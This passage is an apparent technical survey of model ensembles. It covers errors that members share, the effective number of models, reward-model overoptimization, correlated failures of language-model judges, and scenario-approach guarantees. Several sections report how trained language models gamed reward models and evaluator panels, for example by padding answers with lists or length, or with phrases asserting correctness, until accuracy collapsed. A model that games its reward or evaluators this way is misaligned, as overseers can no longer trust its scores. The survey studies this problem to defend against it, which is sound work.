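| True return | 60 | 40 |
| Shared error | 0 | +30 |
| Five scores | 56, 58, 60, 62, 64 | 66, 68, 70, 72, 74 |
| Average | 60 | 70 |
| Average of the two worst | 57 | 67 |
| Worst | 56 | 66 |
| Standard deviation of the scores | 2.8 | 2.8 |

Every rule scores the exploit 10 points above the other plan. Averaging shrinks the member-specific errors but not the shared error c. A disagreement penalty lowers both plans' scores by the same amount, whatever its weight, because c cancels when the planner compares the members with one another.

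The error in the worst-case rule's score is c plus the lowest member-specific error. The score is no higher than the true return only if at least one member does not overrate the plan. Here that would require a member-specific error of −30 or lower, and the lowest is −4.

With errors like these, all the members can often overrate the same plan. Suppose each of five members has a normally distributed error with mean zero, and any two members' errors have a correlation of 0.5. Member j's error can then be written as a multiple of xⱼ − x₀, where x₀, x₁, …, x₅ are independent draws from the same normal distribution. All five members overrate a plan exactly when x₀ is the smallest of the six draws, which happens with probability 1/6, compared with 1/32 if the errors were independent. Out of a thousand plans, the worst-case rule would overrate about 167 instead of 31, and the search favors plans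 from that group.

The figure of 1/6 depends on the errors being jointly normal. Chen (2026) explains in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that correlations between pairs of models cannot determine how often all of them fail together. For example, three models might each overrate half of all plans, with the first two doing so independently. If the third overrates a plan exactly when both or neither of the first two do, all three overrate a quarter of the plans. If the third overrates a plan exactly when only one of the first two does, the three never all overrate the same plan. In both cases, any two of the models are independent, so every pair has a correlation of zero.

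Chen also analyzes a mixture in which all the models fail together on a fraction π of cases and otherwise fail independently with probability α. All m models then fail with probability π + (1 − π)αᵐ. With π = 0.02 and α = 0.2, this is 2.03% for five models and never falls below 2%, however many are added. A normal model fitted to the pairwise correlations would wrongly predict that it falls to zero. When Chen tested 67 language models on mathematics problems, every model failed on 5.2% of them, more than twice what such a fit predicted, though that rate rests on only 17 problems.

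### The effective number of models

Averaging is the easiest rule to analyze. Let each of J members have an error variance of σ², and let ρ be the average correlation between two members' errors. The variance of the average error contains J variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances of ρσ², all divided by J²:

variance of the average error = σ² × [1 + (J − 1)ρ]/J.

Independent members would give σ²/J, so the correlated ensemble is worth

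J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent members. Five members with a correlation of 0.5 have an effective number of 5/3, or 1.67. Adding more can never raise it above 1/ρ, which is 2. Survey statisticians have long used this formula for samples whose members resemble one another. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine language models that grade text and found an effective number of 2.18.

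*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) combines this variance with the selection effect. It studies ensembles of judges, which are language models or other trained networks that score answers to a prompt. An answer corresponds to a plan, a judge to a model, and an answer's quality to a plan's true return.

Suppose the average error has mean zero and its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v. The calculation for a single model then carries over with √v in place of s. The best-scoring of K candidates exceeds its true value by at most √(2v ln K) on average. With σ² = 1, the bounds are:

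| Models | Variance of the average error | Bound, 1,000 candidates | Bound, 1,000,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.0 | 3.72 | 5.26 |
| Five, correlation 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.88 | 4.07 |
| Infinitely many, correlation 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.63 | 3.72 |
| Five, independent | 0.2 | 1.66 | 2.35 |

With a thousand candidates, going from one model to five correlated models lowers the bound from 3.72 to 2.88, and adding infinitely many more would lower it only to 2.63. Searching a million candidates cancels the gain, because the bound for the five models rises to 4.07, above the 3.72 for one model and a thousand candidates.

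If the bound for a single model reaches a given value at K candidates, the bound for an ensemble reaches that value at K raised to the power of the effective number. For a single model, the bound is 3.72 at 1,000 candidates. For five models with a correlation of 0.5, it reaches 3.72 at 1,000^(5/3), or 100,000, candidates, and for five independent models, at 1,000⁵, or a thousand trillion.

The planner may also miss a better candidate. Afrin and Shihab bound this loss at 2√(2v ln K), or 5.76 for the five correlated models and a thousand candidates. The factor of two arises because the planner may both overrate the plan it chooses and underrate the best one. A shared error that is the same for every plan, such as overrating each by 10, causes no such loss because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

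Some error also remains, however many models are combined, when the models only answer yes or no and nobody searches for their errors. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) assumes that a normally distributed difficulty affects all the models. If each model is wrong on 20% of questions and the underlying correlation between models is 0.5, even the best way of combining infinitely many models' answers is wrong on about 12%.

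### How low disagreement can accompany high risk

Disagreement, measured as the variance of the members' scores around their average, has an expected value of σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J when the members have no constant offsets from one another. Adding the variance of the average error gives exactly σ². For a fixed σ², whatever part of the error does not show up as disagreement remains in the average. With five members and σ² = 1:

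| Correlation | Expected disagreement | Variance of the average error | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 1.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Someone choosing between these ensembles by how well their members agree would pick the worst one. This is consistent with the experiments in which disagreement ranked a model's errors well, because sparse data can increase both the error that members share and the errors that differ between them. Disagreement then also signals the shared error. But a shared error with another cause, such as a miscalibrated sensor, can occur without any disagreement.

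### The identification limit

Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal an error that every model shares. For any set of true returns and shared errors that fits the scores, adding an amount h to a plan's true return and subtracting h from its shared error leaves every model's score unchanged. Anything a planner could calculate from the scores is therefore unchanged too. The amount h can differ from plan to plan, as long as it averages zero so that the errors keep their mean of zero.

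In the table of two plans, the exploit's scores of 66 to 74 fit a true return of 40 with a shared error of 30 just as well as a true return of 70 with no shared error. Adding more ensemble members of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the sum, 70. Separating the true return from the shared error requires either an outside measurement or an assumption about their structure.

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) takes the second route, looking for several hidden factors behind a panel's scores, such as an answer's quality and length. One version assumes that quality causes the strongest variation common to all the judges. On six sets of rated texts, it reduced error by an average of 17% compared with simply averaging the scores. But if the judges respond more strongly to length than to quality, the method can mistake length for quality. For such cases, Zhao and colleagues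 suggest adding a small set of human ratings as an outside measurement.

### Why one noisy measurement is not enough

For a robot, the obvious outside measurement is a trial on the real machine. Its result is the true return plus some noise η, because the robot may have a lucky run or a sensor may misread. The researcher subtracts the result from each member's score to estimate that member's error and gets

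c + uⱼ − η.

The same noise term, −η, appears in every member's estimated error, so it looks exactly like a shared error. If the noise has variance τ² and is independent of the models' errors, it adds τ² to the apparent variance of the average error and leaves disagreement unchanged. For the five models with a correlation of 0.5, noise with a variance of 0.4 would raise the apparent variance from 0.6 to 1.0, making the ensemble seem no better than a single model.

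In the walking-robot model that Singh tested, one-step errors were about eight times as large as the disagreement among its members. This ratio suggests that the members shared most of their error, but noise in the recordings could account for some of it.

Two measurements of the same plan remove the problem if their noise is independent. Write ē for the average error of the ensemble. One measurement gives an estimate of ē − η₁ and the other gives ē − η₂. Their product, averaged over many plans, is

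E[(ē − η₁)(ē − η₂)] = E[ē²],

because every term containing noise averages to zero. The result is the variance of the average error, without the added τ². In a simulation with 200,000 draws and a true variance of 0.625, Afrin and Shihab got these estimates:

| Noise variance | One measurement | Two measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.621 | 0.621 |
| 0.25 | 0.871 | 0.622 |
| 0.5 | 1.121 | 0.623 |
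| 1 | 1.626 | 0.623 |

Two separate runs on the robot can average out luck in this way, but they can't remove a fault common to both, such as a miscalibrated camera. The measurements must also be free of the models' errors. If the judges and the measuring instrument both favor long answers, the subtraction partly cancels that preference and makes the shared error look too small. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend measurements that work differently, such as an exact check of an answer combined with a separate judge.

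### Tests with real judges

Afrin and Shihab first tested their bounds using artificial, normally distributed errors, across 120 combinations of panel size, correlation and number of candidates. No average exceeded its bound. The bound on lost quality was very loose, since the actual loss never exceeded 12% of the bound.

They then used reward models, networks trained to predict which answers people prefer, to choose the best of 32 answers from each of two small language models. A separate reward model, kept out of the panels, measured quality. Using four reward models instead of one reduced the overrating of the chosen answer from 1.19 to 0.80 for one language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. The gap in quality between the chosen answer and the best of the 32 shrank less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. The four reward models had an effective number of only about 1.5,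 though noise in the single measure of quality may have made this estimate too low.

A further experiment used school mathematics questions, where a program could check the answers exactly. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each question, and five judges scored them. On the 120 test questions, the scoring rules performed as follows:

| Rule | Questions with a correct answer chosen |
|---|---|
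| Best single judge | 9 |
| CARE | 11 |
| Plain average | 12 |
| Worst score | 13 |
| Average minus a disagreement penalty | 13 |
| Average weighted to reduce variance | 13 |
| Perfect choice | 44 |

The worst-case rule and the disagreement penalty each got one more question right than the plain average, a difference far too small to rank the rules. All the rules missed most of the questions that had a correct answer available. Across all possible panels, five judges chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. The panel reduced overrating much more clearly than it improved the choices.

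A second independent measurement was hard to find. Two reward models from different families ranked the mathematics answers in moderately similar orders, with a correlation of 0.42. On open-ended prompts the correlation was −0.21, so at least one of the models must have been a poor measure of quality.

Afrin and Shihab also derive a guarantee that uses two measurements and requires scores to lie within a known range instead of having near-normal tails. On the mathematics questions, every resulting bound was as wide as the range of possible values, so the guarantee was uninformative. They had only 80 pairs of answers for estimating the variance, and the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, while the typical estimate was 0.017. Shrinking the allowance to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

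### Where the derivation stops

The bound of √(2v ln K) assumes that the error distribution has well-behaved tails, which the variance alone doesn't guarantee. Suppose all five models are exactly right about most plans but overestimate the return of one plan in a thousand by 30. The variance of the error is about 0.9, so the formula gives 3.5 for a thousand candidates. But a search over a thousand randomly drawn plans has a 63% chance of including at least one overestimated plan. If it does, and the plans' true returns are similar, the search will select an overestimated plan.

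The basic result also assumes that the candidates come from a fixed distribution. Afrin and Shihab extend it to searches that use earlier scores to choose the next candidate, but only if the search stays calibrated. This means that, given everything the search has found so far, the next candidate's average error must still have mean zero and equally light tails.

An optimizer that improves a plan step by step can easily break this condition. Once it finds a plan with a shared error of +2, it tries small variations on it. Most of them depend on the same false physics, so their expected error is close to +2 instead of zero. Afrin and Shihab say their result does not cover repeated policy training that moves into regions where calibration fails.

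A variance measured on ordinary plans may be far too small for the plans an optimizer eventually reaches. ME-TRPO and MBPO partly avoid this problem because they check the latest policy against newly collected data from outside the models, which offline methods cannot do.

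## How often separately built models fail together

The best measurements of shared error come from language models that judge text or answer questions, because researchers can check thousands of their answers against a key. Checking a robot simulator takes trials on the real machine. The error rates measured in language models can't be applied directly to physics engines, but the causes of shared error carry over better. Whether they model physics or judge text, ensemble members tend to fail together when they learn from the same data, rest on the same assumptions or face the same hard cases.

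### Reward models with different seeds

When developers train a language model with a reward model, the reward model fills the role that a simulator has in robotics. The language model learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If training goes on long enough, the scores often keep rising after the real quality of the answers has begun to fall. Researchers call this overoptimization, and it corresponds to exploiting a simulator.

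Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested ensembles of five reward models as a defense. All five started from the same pretrained network and trained on the same data. They differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the data. A much larger "gold" reward model labeled the training examples and graded the final answers in place of humans. In some runs the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels, because human raters disagree at about that rate.

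They combined the scores by taking the average, the worst score, or the average minus a penalty for variance. When the search picked the best-scoring of up to 12,500 answers, the worst-score rule and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization. Averaging did not prevent it when the labels were noisy. All three rules improved on a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

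Overoptimization was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. The worst-case rule and the variance penalty reduced it, but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. With a single reward model, that penalty had to be 20 times as large, which limited performance considerably.

The gold model both labeled the data and graded the answers, so any bias in its preferences counted as correct, which favors ensembles. Human labels can contain unwanted biases, and every reward model trained on those labels may learn them.

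Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human labels for two of their three tasks and made the ensemble members differ more by varying pretraining as well as fine-tuning. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a network learns from general text, and fine-tuning is the shorter stage that turns it into a reward model. The researchers pretrained five networks with different seeds, which changed both the starting weights and the sample of text, then fine-tuned each one with five more seeds. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on familiar data. They disagreed more about answers selected by a search, especially when the models came from different pretraining runs.

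In one test, a language model wrote many summaries of a forum post and the reward models chose the best. A larger reward model then judged how often the chosen summary beat one from the original language model:

| Reward models used to choose | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One | 85.3% |
| Five with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Five with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

The rule for combining the scores generally made little difference, and taking the worst score was inferior overall.

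Even members with separate pretraining shared certain weaknesses. Eisenstein and colleagues identified five patterns that reinforcement learning exploited:

| Task | Pattern | Change during training |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful conversation | Answers written as lists | From 8% in the preference data to about 50% |
| Summaries of forum posts | Longer summaries | Length doubled |
| Summaries of forum posts | Copying from the original | Overlap with the original doubled |
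| Factually accurate summaries | Shorter summaries | Length fell rapidly |
| Factually accurate summaries | Leaving out numbers | Use of numbers fell rapidly |

All the members scored these changes as improvements, so combining the scores by a different rule would not have removed the incentive to make them. The lists are the most puzzling, because preferred and rejected answers in the training data used them about equally often. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases, but that reinforcement learning moves the answers far from those cases, where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong way.

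The larger reward model used for grading had a similar weakness because it was trained on the same preference data as the ensemble members. When the researchers graded the answers with PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those data, they found more exploitation.

### Training against four evaluators

Members from separate developers might seem safer than members that differ only by seed. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) tested such a group while training a small language model on school mathematics. An evaluator read each solution and the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability the evaluator assigned to "Yes".

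When the model evaluated itself, its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to the result of training with the true answers. When the researchers continued training far beyond that point, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The solutions were full of phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", or repeated the final answer over and over.

Next they used four evaluators: the model itself, Llama 3.2, SmolLM3 and Mistral Nemo. The reward was the average of the logarithms of the probabilities they gave to "Yes", which penalizes a single low probability more heavily than an ordinary average does. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the average probability is about 0.75, but the average logarithm corresponds to a probability of only 0.31. The reward rose more smoothly with four evaluators, but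 accuracy still collapsed. The model had learned styles of reasoning that most of the evaluators scored highly even when the answer was wrong.

Rentschler and Roberts suspect that the solutions exploited a general tendency to agree. The evaluators were all fairly small, and one was also the model being trained, so a stronger panel might have resisted exploitation for longer. But adding three evaluators from other developers did not remove the weakness.

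Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, trained a reward model containing several sub-networks, then averaged the sub-networks' weights to make one ordinary network. They compared this approach with ensembles of four reward models using the three scoring rules from Coste and colleagues. In reinforcement learning, the better versions of the averaged model generally earned higher gold scores than the ensembles did under any of the three rules, although some of those scores later declined from their peak.

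The sub-networks all started as copies of the same layers, so their success is weak evidence that their errors were independent. Averaging may have helped by making the reward smoother. In MBPO, smoothing the value function similarly replaced an ensemble. The gold model had also trained on the same preference data, so it may have missed errors that it shared with the others.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

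Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right. To avoid counting this as shared error, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. They measured how often the two had chosen the same wrong option, using answers from two public leaderboards:

| | Helm | Hugging Face |
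|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Agreement expected from random wrong answers | 33% | 13% |
| Actual agreement | 60% | 42% |

More accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers, even after the researchers accounted for shared companies and, where they had the data, for shared architectures and similar sizes. On Helm, their regression predicts 74% agreement between two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation above the average accuracy. Coming from the same company adds only 2 percentage points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a company adds about 7 points and sharing an architecture about 8, while raising both models' accuracy by one standard deviation adds 5.

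Models from different companies can also be near duplicates. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

The 33% baseline assumes that the three wrong options are equally likely to be chosen. If they instead receive 70%, 20% and 10% of mistakes, two models that choose independently will agree 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54% of the time when both are wrong. Some of the observed agreement may therefore come from the questions rather than from how the models were built. The cause matters for explaining the errors, but a search can exploit a wrong option that every model tends to choose, whatever the cause.

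Voting helps less when models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 questions with four options each. On average, 87% of the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option. A majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 74.6% for the average model and 90.5% for the best one. If the models had had the same individual accuracies but made independent errors, the vote would have been right about 98% of the time.

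At least one of the models was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues take this to mean that the group collectively knows the answers, but it is weak evidence for that, because at least one of 15 random guessers would be right on 98.7% of four-option questions (1 − 0.75¹⁵).

A group can also share a particular kind of mistake. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors were independent, the expected number of such items in the whole test would be less than one. About half of the confusions on those items came from wrongly labeling something a contradiction.

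### How measurements can exaggerate shared error

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports an even stronger link between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The three models gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from a forecasting website. Their errors, calculated as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro concludes that the models amount to one forecaster with some noise.

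But subtracting the same outcome from both forecasts creates a correlation by itself. Suppose half the questions resolve as yes, and two forecasters independently pick probabilities at random between 0 and 1. The outcomes have a variance of 1/4 and each set of forecasts has a variance of 1/12, so the correlation between the errors is

(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75.

Two forecasters with nothing in common would look almost as closely connected as the three models, so the figure of 0.77 doesn't establish that the models share many errors, though they may. Their average bias is better evidence, because all three overestimated the chance of yes, by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points. Averaging their forecasts therefore leaves a bias of 11 points.

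Mistakes in the answer key can also make models' errors look falsely correlated, as Afrin and Shihab's analysis of noisy measurements implies. This matters most for accurate models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked language models to pick the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 matched the reference labels 92% of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. By the effective-number formula, the three judges were equivalent to 1.41 independent ones. Five weaker judges with publicly available weights matched the labels 66% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of only 0.20.

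Suppose instead that several judges make independent mistakes on 5% of items and that 4% of the reference labels are wrong. Nearly all the judges will appear to fail together on the mislabeled items. Their measured accuracy will be 91%, and their errors will appear to have a correlation of 0.40 even though their real errors are independent. If the judges are wrong on 35% of items, the same bad labels produce a correlation of only about 0.015.

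Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of bad labels on their main group of ten weaker judges. Flipping up to 10% of the labels raised the correlation only from 0.208 to 0.226. This is less reassuring for the leading models, because bad labels could account for a much larger share of their few apparent errors. When the researchers adjusted for how difficult each item was for the weaker judges, the correlation among the leading models barely changed.

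An average correlation can also be misleadingly low. When Hossain and colleagues concentrated errors in a smaller group of judges, the measured correlation could fall even as majority decisions became less reliable.

Numerical estimates allow a closer look at shared errors, because each error has a size and a direction. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 models to 529 questions that call for a rough estimate. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an answer a hundred times too large has an error of 2.

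The models' average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83. The true answers ranged from 10⁻²⁹ to 10⁹⁰, and the most extreme ones inflated the correlation. Every model also overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. After the researchers limited the influence of extreme cases and removed this shared trend, the correlation was still 0.60 to 0.69. Removing questions with suspected mistakes in the answer key changed the models' shared error only slightly.

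Asking the same model repeatedly helped very little, because 91% of the variance in a typical model's errors came from the error it repeated on every attempt at a question. Averaging 30 attempts reduced the typical error by 1.7%, whereas the reduction would have been at least 74% if the attempts had been unbiased on each question. When copies of a model saw one another's answers and revised their own, the spread of answers fell by 93%, but the repeated error did not change and the copies did not become noticeably more accurate.

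### Separately written programs and climate models

One way to make software more reliable is to have several teams write the same program and combine the versions' outputs by vote. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a hypothetical system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor.

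Across a million random tests, six of the programs never failed and the rest each succeeded more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as would be expected if their failures were independent.

Teams don't have to copy from one another for this to happen. Eckhardt and Lee had shown why in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985). Let θ(x) be the probability that a team's program fails on input x. Two teams working separately both produce programs that fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance of a joint failure is

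E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

If programs failed independently, the chance of two failing together would equal the first term alone. The second term is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others. Suppose half of all teams' programs fail on 1% of the inputs and none fail on the rest. Each program then fails on 0.5% of inputs on average. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.0025% of inputs, but in this example they do so on 0.25%, a hundred times as often.

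The same reasoning applies to physics engines if certain contacts or materials are hard for every developer to simulate. *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the analysis to teams that use different methods, A and B. The covariance between θ_A and θ_B then replaces the variance, and it can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the programs can fail together less often than independence predicts. Choosing methods with different hard cases may therefore reduce shared failures more than keeping the teams apart.

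Climate models are a closer counterpart to a robot's physics engines because they also simulate a physical system. Research centers share code, and even unrelated models often use similar approximations for clouds and other processes too small to simulate directly. In *On the Effective Number of Climate Models* (2011), Pennell and Reichler compared how well 24 models reproduced the climate of the twentieth century. Based on the similarities in their errors, they estimated that the 24 models were equivalent to between 7.5 and 9 independent ones. Similarities between models from the same center explained only part of this reduction.

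Many of the climate models make the same well-known error of simulating far too much rain in a band of the Pacific south of the equator.

### What increases diversity, and by how much

The same studies measured several ways of making a group more diverse:

| Change | Effect on independence | Effect on results |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a copy of a judge trained with another seed | Effective number rises by 0.11 | – |
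| Varying pretraining seeds instead of fine-tuning seeds | More disagreement about selected answers | Win rate rises from 87.3% to 90.0% |
| Adding five weaker judges to six leading ones | Effective number rises from 1.88 to 3.83 | Majority vote improves from 90.0% to 91.5% |
| Mixing five models of similar accuracy instead of using copies of one | Different models' answers have less correlated errors than one model's repeated answers | Error falls by 6.6% |
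| Sampling more random answers from each model | Spread becomes about four times as large | Error changes by about 1% at most |

Using models from different companies did not by itself make their errors less correlated. In Hossain and colleagues' test, leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three versions of Gemini. The correlation between leading and weaker models was 0.07, which explains why mixing them doubled the effective number.

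A higher effective number doesn't guarantee a better decision, because weak judges also add more errors of their own. A vote among only GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was right 93.3% of the time, more often than the mixed group of 11. On a second dataset, where the leading models were less accurate, the mixed group did better, at 71.3% to 68.0%.

Fortuna and Bertalanič found that the accuracy of an ensemble's members mattered far more than their diversity. None of the 4,928 mixtures they tried significantly outperformed an ensemble made up of copies of the most accurate model. Among mixtures of five models, the members' average accuracy predicted the ensemble's error almost perfectly, while the correlation between their errors had almost no predictive value.

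These comparisons used fixed questions that nobody had chosen to exploit the models, whereas a planner searches for false high scores. A weak member can lower accuracy on ordinary cases and still block an exploit under the worst-case rule, provided it doesn't share the error. None of these studies measured how often that happens.

In the mathematics experiment, a few correct answers helped more than the three extra evaluators. When the researchers gave the evaluator the correct answers to 1% of the training questions, long training reduced accuracy only slightly, and with 10%, accuracy stayed stable. Correct answers are easy to supply for school mathematics, but for a robot the nearest equivalent would be testing about one plan in a hundred on the real machine.

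## What can be proved about a plan that passes every model

If a plan succeeds in all of many randomly drawn models, designers can prove a precise claim about how it would perform in further draws, but they need stronger assumptions to prove one about the real system.

### Passing N random models

If a plan fails in a fraction e of a distribution of models, it passes N independent draws with probability (1 − e)ᴺ. For e = 0.1% and N = 3,000, this probability is just under 5%. If a plan passes 3,000 draws, a designer can therefore be 95% confident that it fails in at most 0.1% of the distribution. For other values of N, the 95% upper limit on e is about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This limit doesn't depend on the number of parameters in the simulator or the shape of the distribution.

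Alamo, Tempo and colleagues (2013) describe a version for returns in *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems*. The designer records the plan's lowest return over N models drawn at random from the distribution. With 95% confidence, at most about 3/N of the distribution would give a lower return.

The designer has to fix the plan before drawing the models. Suppose a search tries a thousand plans on the same 3,000 models, and each plan fails in 0.2% of the distribution. Any one plan has only a 0.25% chance of passing every draw. But if the plans fail in unrelated models, the chance that at least one of the thousand passes is over 90%, and the search will choose it. The same selection effect inflates the best of many scores. Alamo and colleagues show that ln(n/b)/e draws are enough to cover all n plans, where e is the failure rate the designer tolerates and b is the chance of error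 the designer accepts.

### The scenario approach

Most policies have continuous parameters, so a search has infinitely many candidates and that formula doesn't help. Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi dealt with this case in 2005 and 2006 by developing the scenario approach, and Campi and Simone Garatti sharpened the result in 2008. The planner draws N models and finds the best plan that meets a requirement in all of them. The problem has to be convex, which here means that if two plans both meet the requirement in a model, any blend of the two meets it as well. With probability at least 1 − b, the chosen plan then fails in at most a fraction e of the distribution, provided that

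N ≥ (2/e)(ln(1/b) + d),

where d is the number of adjustable numbers in the plan.

A simpler argument for why d matters starts by drawing N + 1 models and setting one aside at random. In a convex problem, there are at most d models whose removal would change the best plan for all N + 1. A plan fitted to the remaining N models can therefore fail in the one set aside only if that model is among those d, which happens with probability at most d/(N + 1).

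For a controller with ten adjustable numbers, a limit of 0.1% and 95% confidence, the bound gives 2,000 × (3 + 10) = 26,000 models. The table compares this with other ways of choosing a plan, for the same limit and confidence:

| How the designer chose the plan | Models needed |
|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | 3,000 |
| Best of 1,000 candidates | 9,900 |
| Best of 1,000,000 candidates | 16,800 |
| Convex problem, 10 adjustable numbers | 26,000 |
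| Convex problem, 100 adjustable numbers | 206,000 |

The formula is simple but loose. Alamo and colleagues reduce the factor of 2 to about 1.6 and replace d with d − 1, which lowers 26,000 to 19,000. Solving the underlying equation numerically gives about 15,700. Lowering the chance of error from 5% to one in a million raises the original formula's result only from 26,000 to 48,000.

Neural networks don't meet the convexity condition, because averaging the weights of two good networks can produce a bad one. Even if the bound applied, it would require about two billion models for a network with a million weights.

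Newer versions of the theory do not require convexity. In *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties*, Carè, Campi and Garatti (2026) use a bound that replaces d with the complexity of the plan. This is the smallest number of the sampled models that would have led to the same plan on their own. A plan with many parameters can therefore get a good bound if only a few models determine it. They also extend the bound to requirements that the designer did not impose during the search. For example, a designer might require only that a controller be stable, then count the sampled models in which it lacks a comfortable margin of stability. Adding that count to the complexity gives a bound on how often the margin will be missing in new models.

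This version, too, assumes that adding models in which the plan already succeeds leaves the plan unchanged, and that adding a model in which it fails changes the plan. Ordinary policy training violates this assumption because any extra model changes the average return and therefore the policy.

A designer can avoid these difficulties by testing the finished policy on fresh models. The limit of 3/N then applies to any policy, including a neural network. Domain randomization suits this procedure well because the designer can freeze the policy after training and draw new models. Nguyen-Le and Matni describe the scenario approach as a predecessor of domain randomization, with the difference that the scenario approach fixes its sample at the start.

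If the policy fails the test and the designer revises it, each new attempt is another chance to pass by luck. Alamo and colleagues compensate by testing each successive candidate on more models, none of them reused from earlier tests. To have less than a 5% chance of ever passing a policy that fails on more than 0.1% of models, the designer needs about 3,500 models for the first candidate, 8,100 for the tenth and 12,700 for the hundredth.

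A test that allows no failures can reject an acceptable plan. In one example, the designer tolerates failure in 10% of models, and the best possible plan fails in about 7.4%. Because the required confidence is high, the first test uses about a hundred models, and the plan has less than a 0.1% chance of passing them all. The procedure can therefore allow some failures if the test uses more models.

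Like SPOTA's guarantee, all of these guarantees apply only to further models drawn from the designer's distribution, so passing 3,000 models gives no information about an error that every model shares. Even if the distribution contains the real robot, the robot is not a random draw from it and may be among the 0.1% of models on which the plan fails.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

A proof about reality has to connect the models to what actually happens. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, do this with Bayes' rule. Their agent starts with a set of world models and a prior probability for each. It can also ask a mentor, either a human or a policy known to be safe, to choose an action in its place. At every step, the agent does the following:

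1. Update the probability of each model using everything observed so far.
2. Take the most probable models in order until their combined probability exceeds β, for example 95%.
3. Find the policy with the highest expected return in its worst model from this group.
4. Draw one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculate the return the mentor would get.
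5. Let the mentor act if that return beats the worst-case return by more than a random positive margin, or if the worst-case return is zero. Otherwise, follow the policy from step 3.

The mentor is there because a pessimistic agent avoids trying anything new. Over time, the agent's policy does at least as well as the mentor's, and the probability that the agent asks for help falls to zero.

By the safety theorem, for any event that has never happened before, the agent will probably never cause its first occurrence if β is close enough to 1. The designers don't need to recognize or describe the event.

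Suppose a warehouse robot has never driven down a loading ramp. Its set of models contains the true model and a "disaster" model that makes the same predictions until the robot uses the ramp, then predicts zero reward forever. Until then, every observation is equally likely under both models, so the ratio of their probabilities stays fixed. As long as the disaster model's probability is above 1 − β, it belongs to the group in step 2, and the worst-case return from using the ramp is zero. The robot will then choose something else or ask its mentor.

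An unlucky run of observations could make the true model look improbable and lower the disaster model's probability with it. But the chance that the true model's probability ever falls to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c. If the disaster model has a prior probability of p, the agent therefore respects the precedent with probability at least

1 − (1 − β)/p.

With p = 0.001, β has to be 99.999% for the bound to reach 99%. At β = 95%, the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing. A fixed β also covers only events whose disaster models have enough prior probability, so an event that takes a long description may not be covered. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, because the early observations can raise the probability of the true model considerably.

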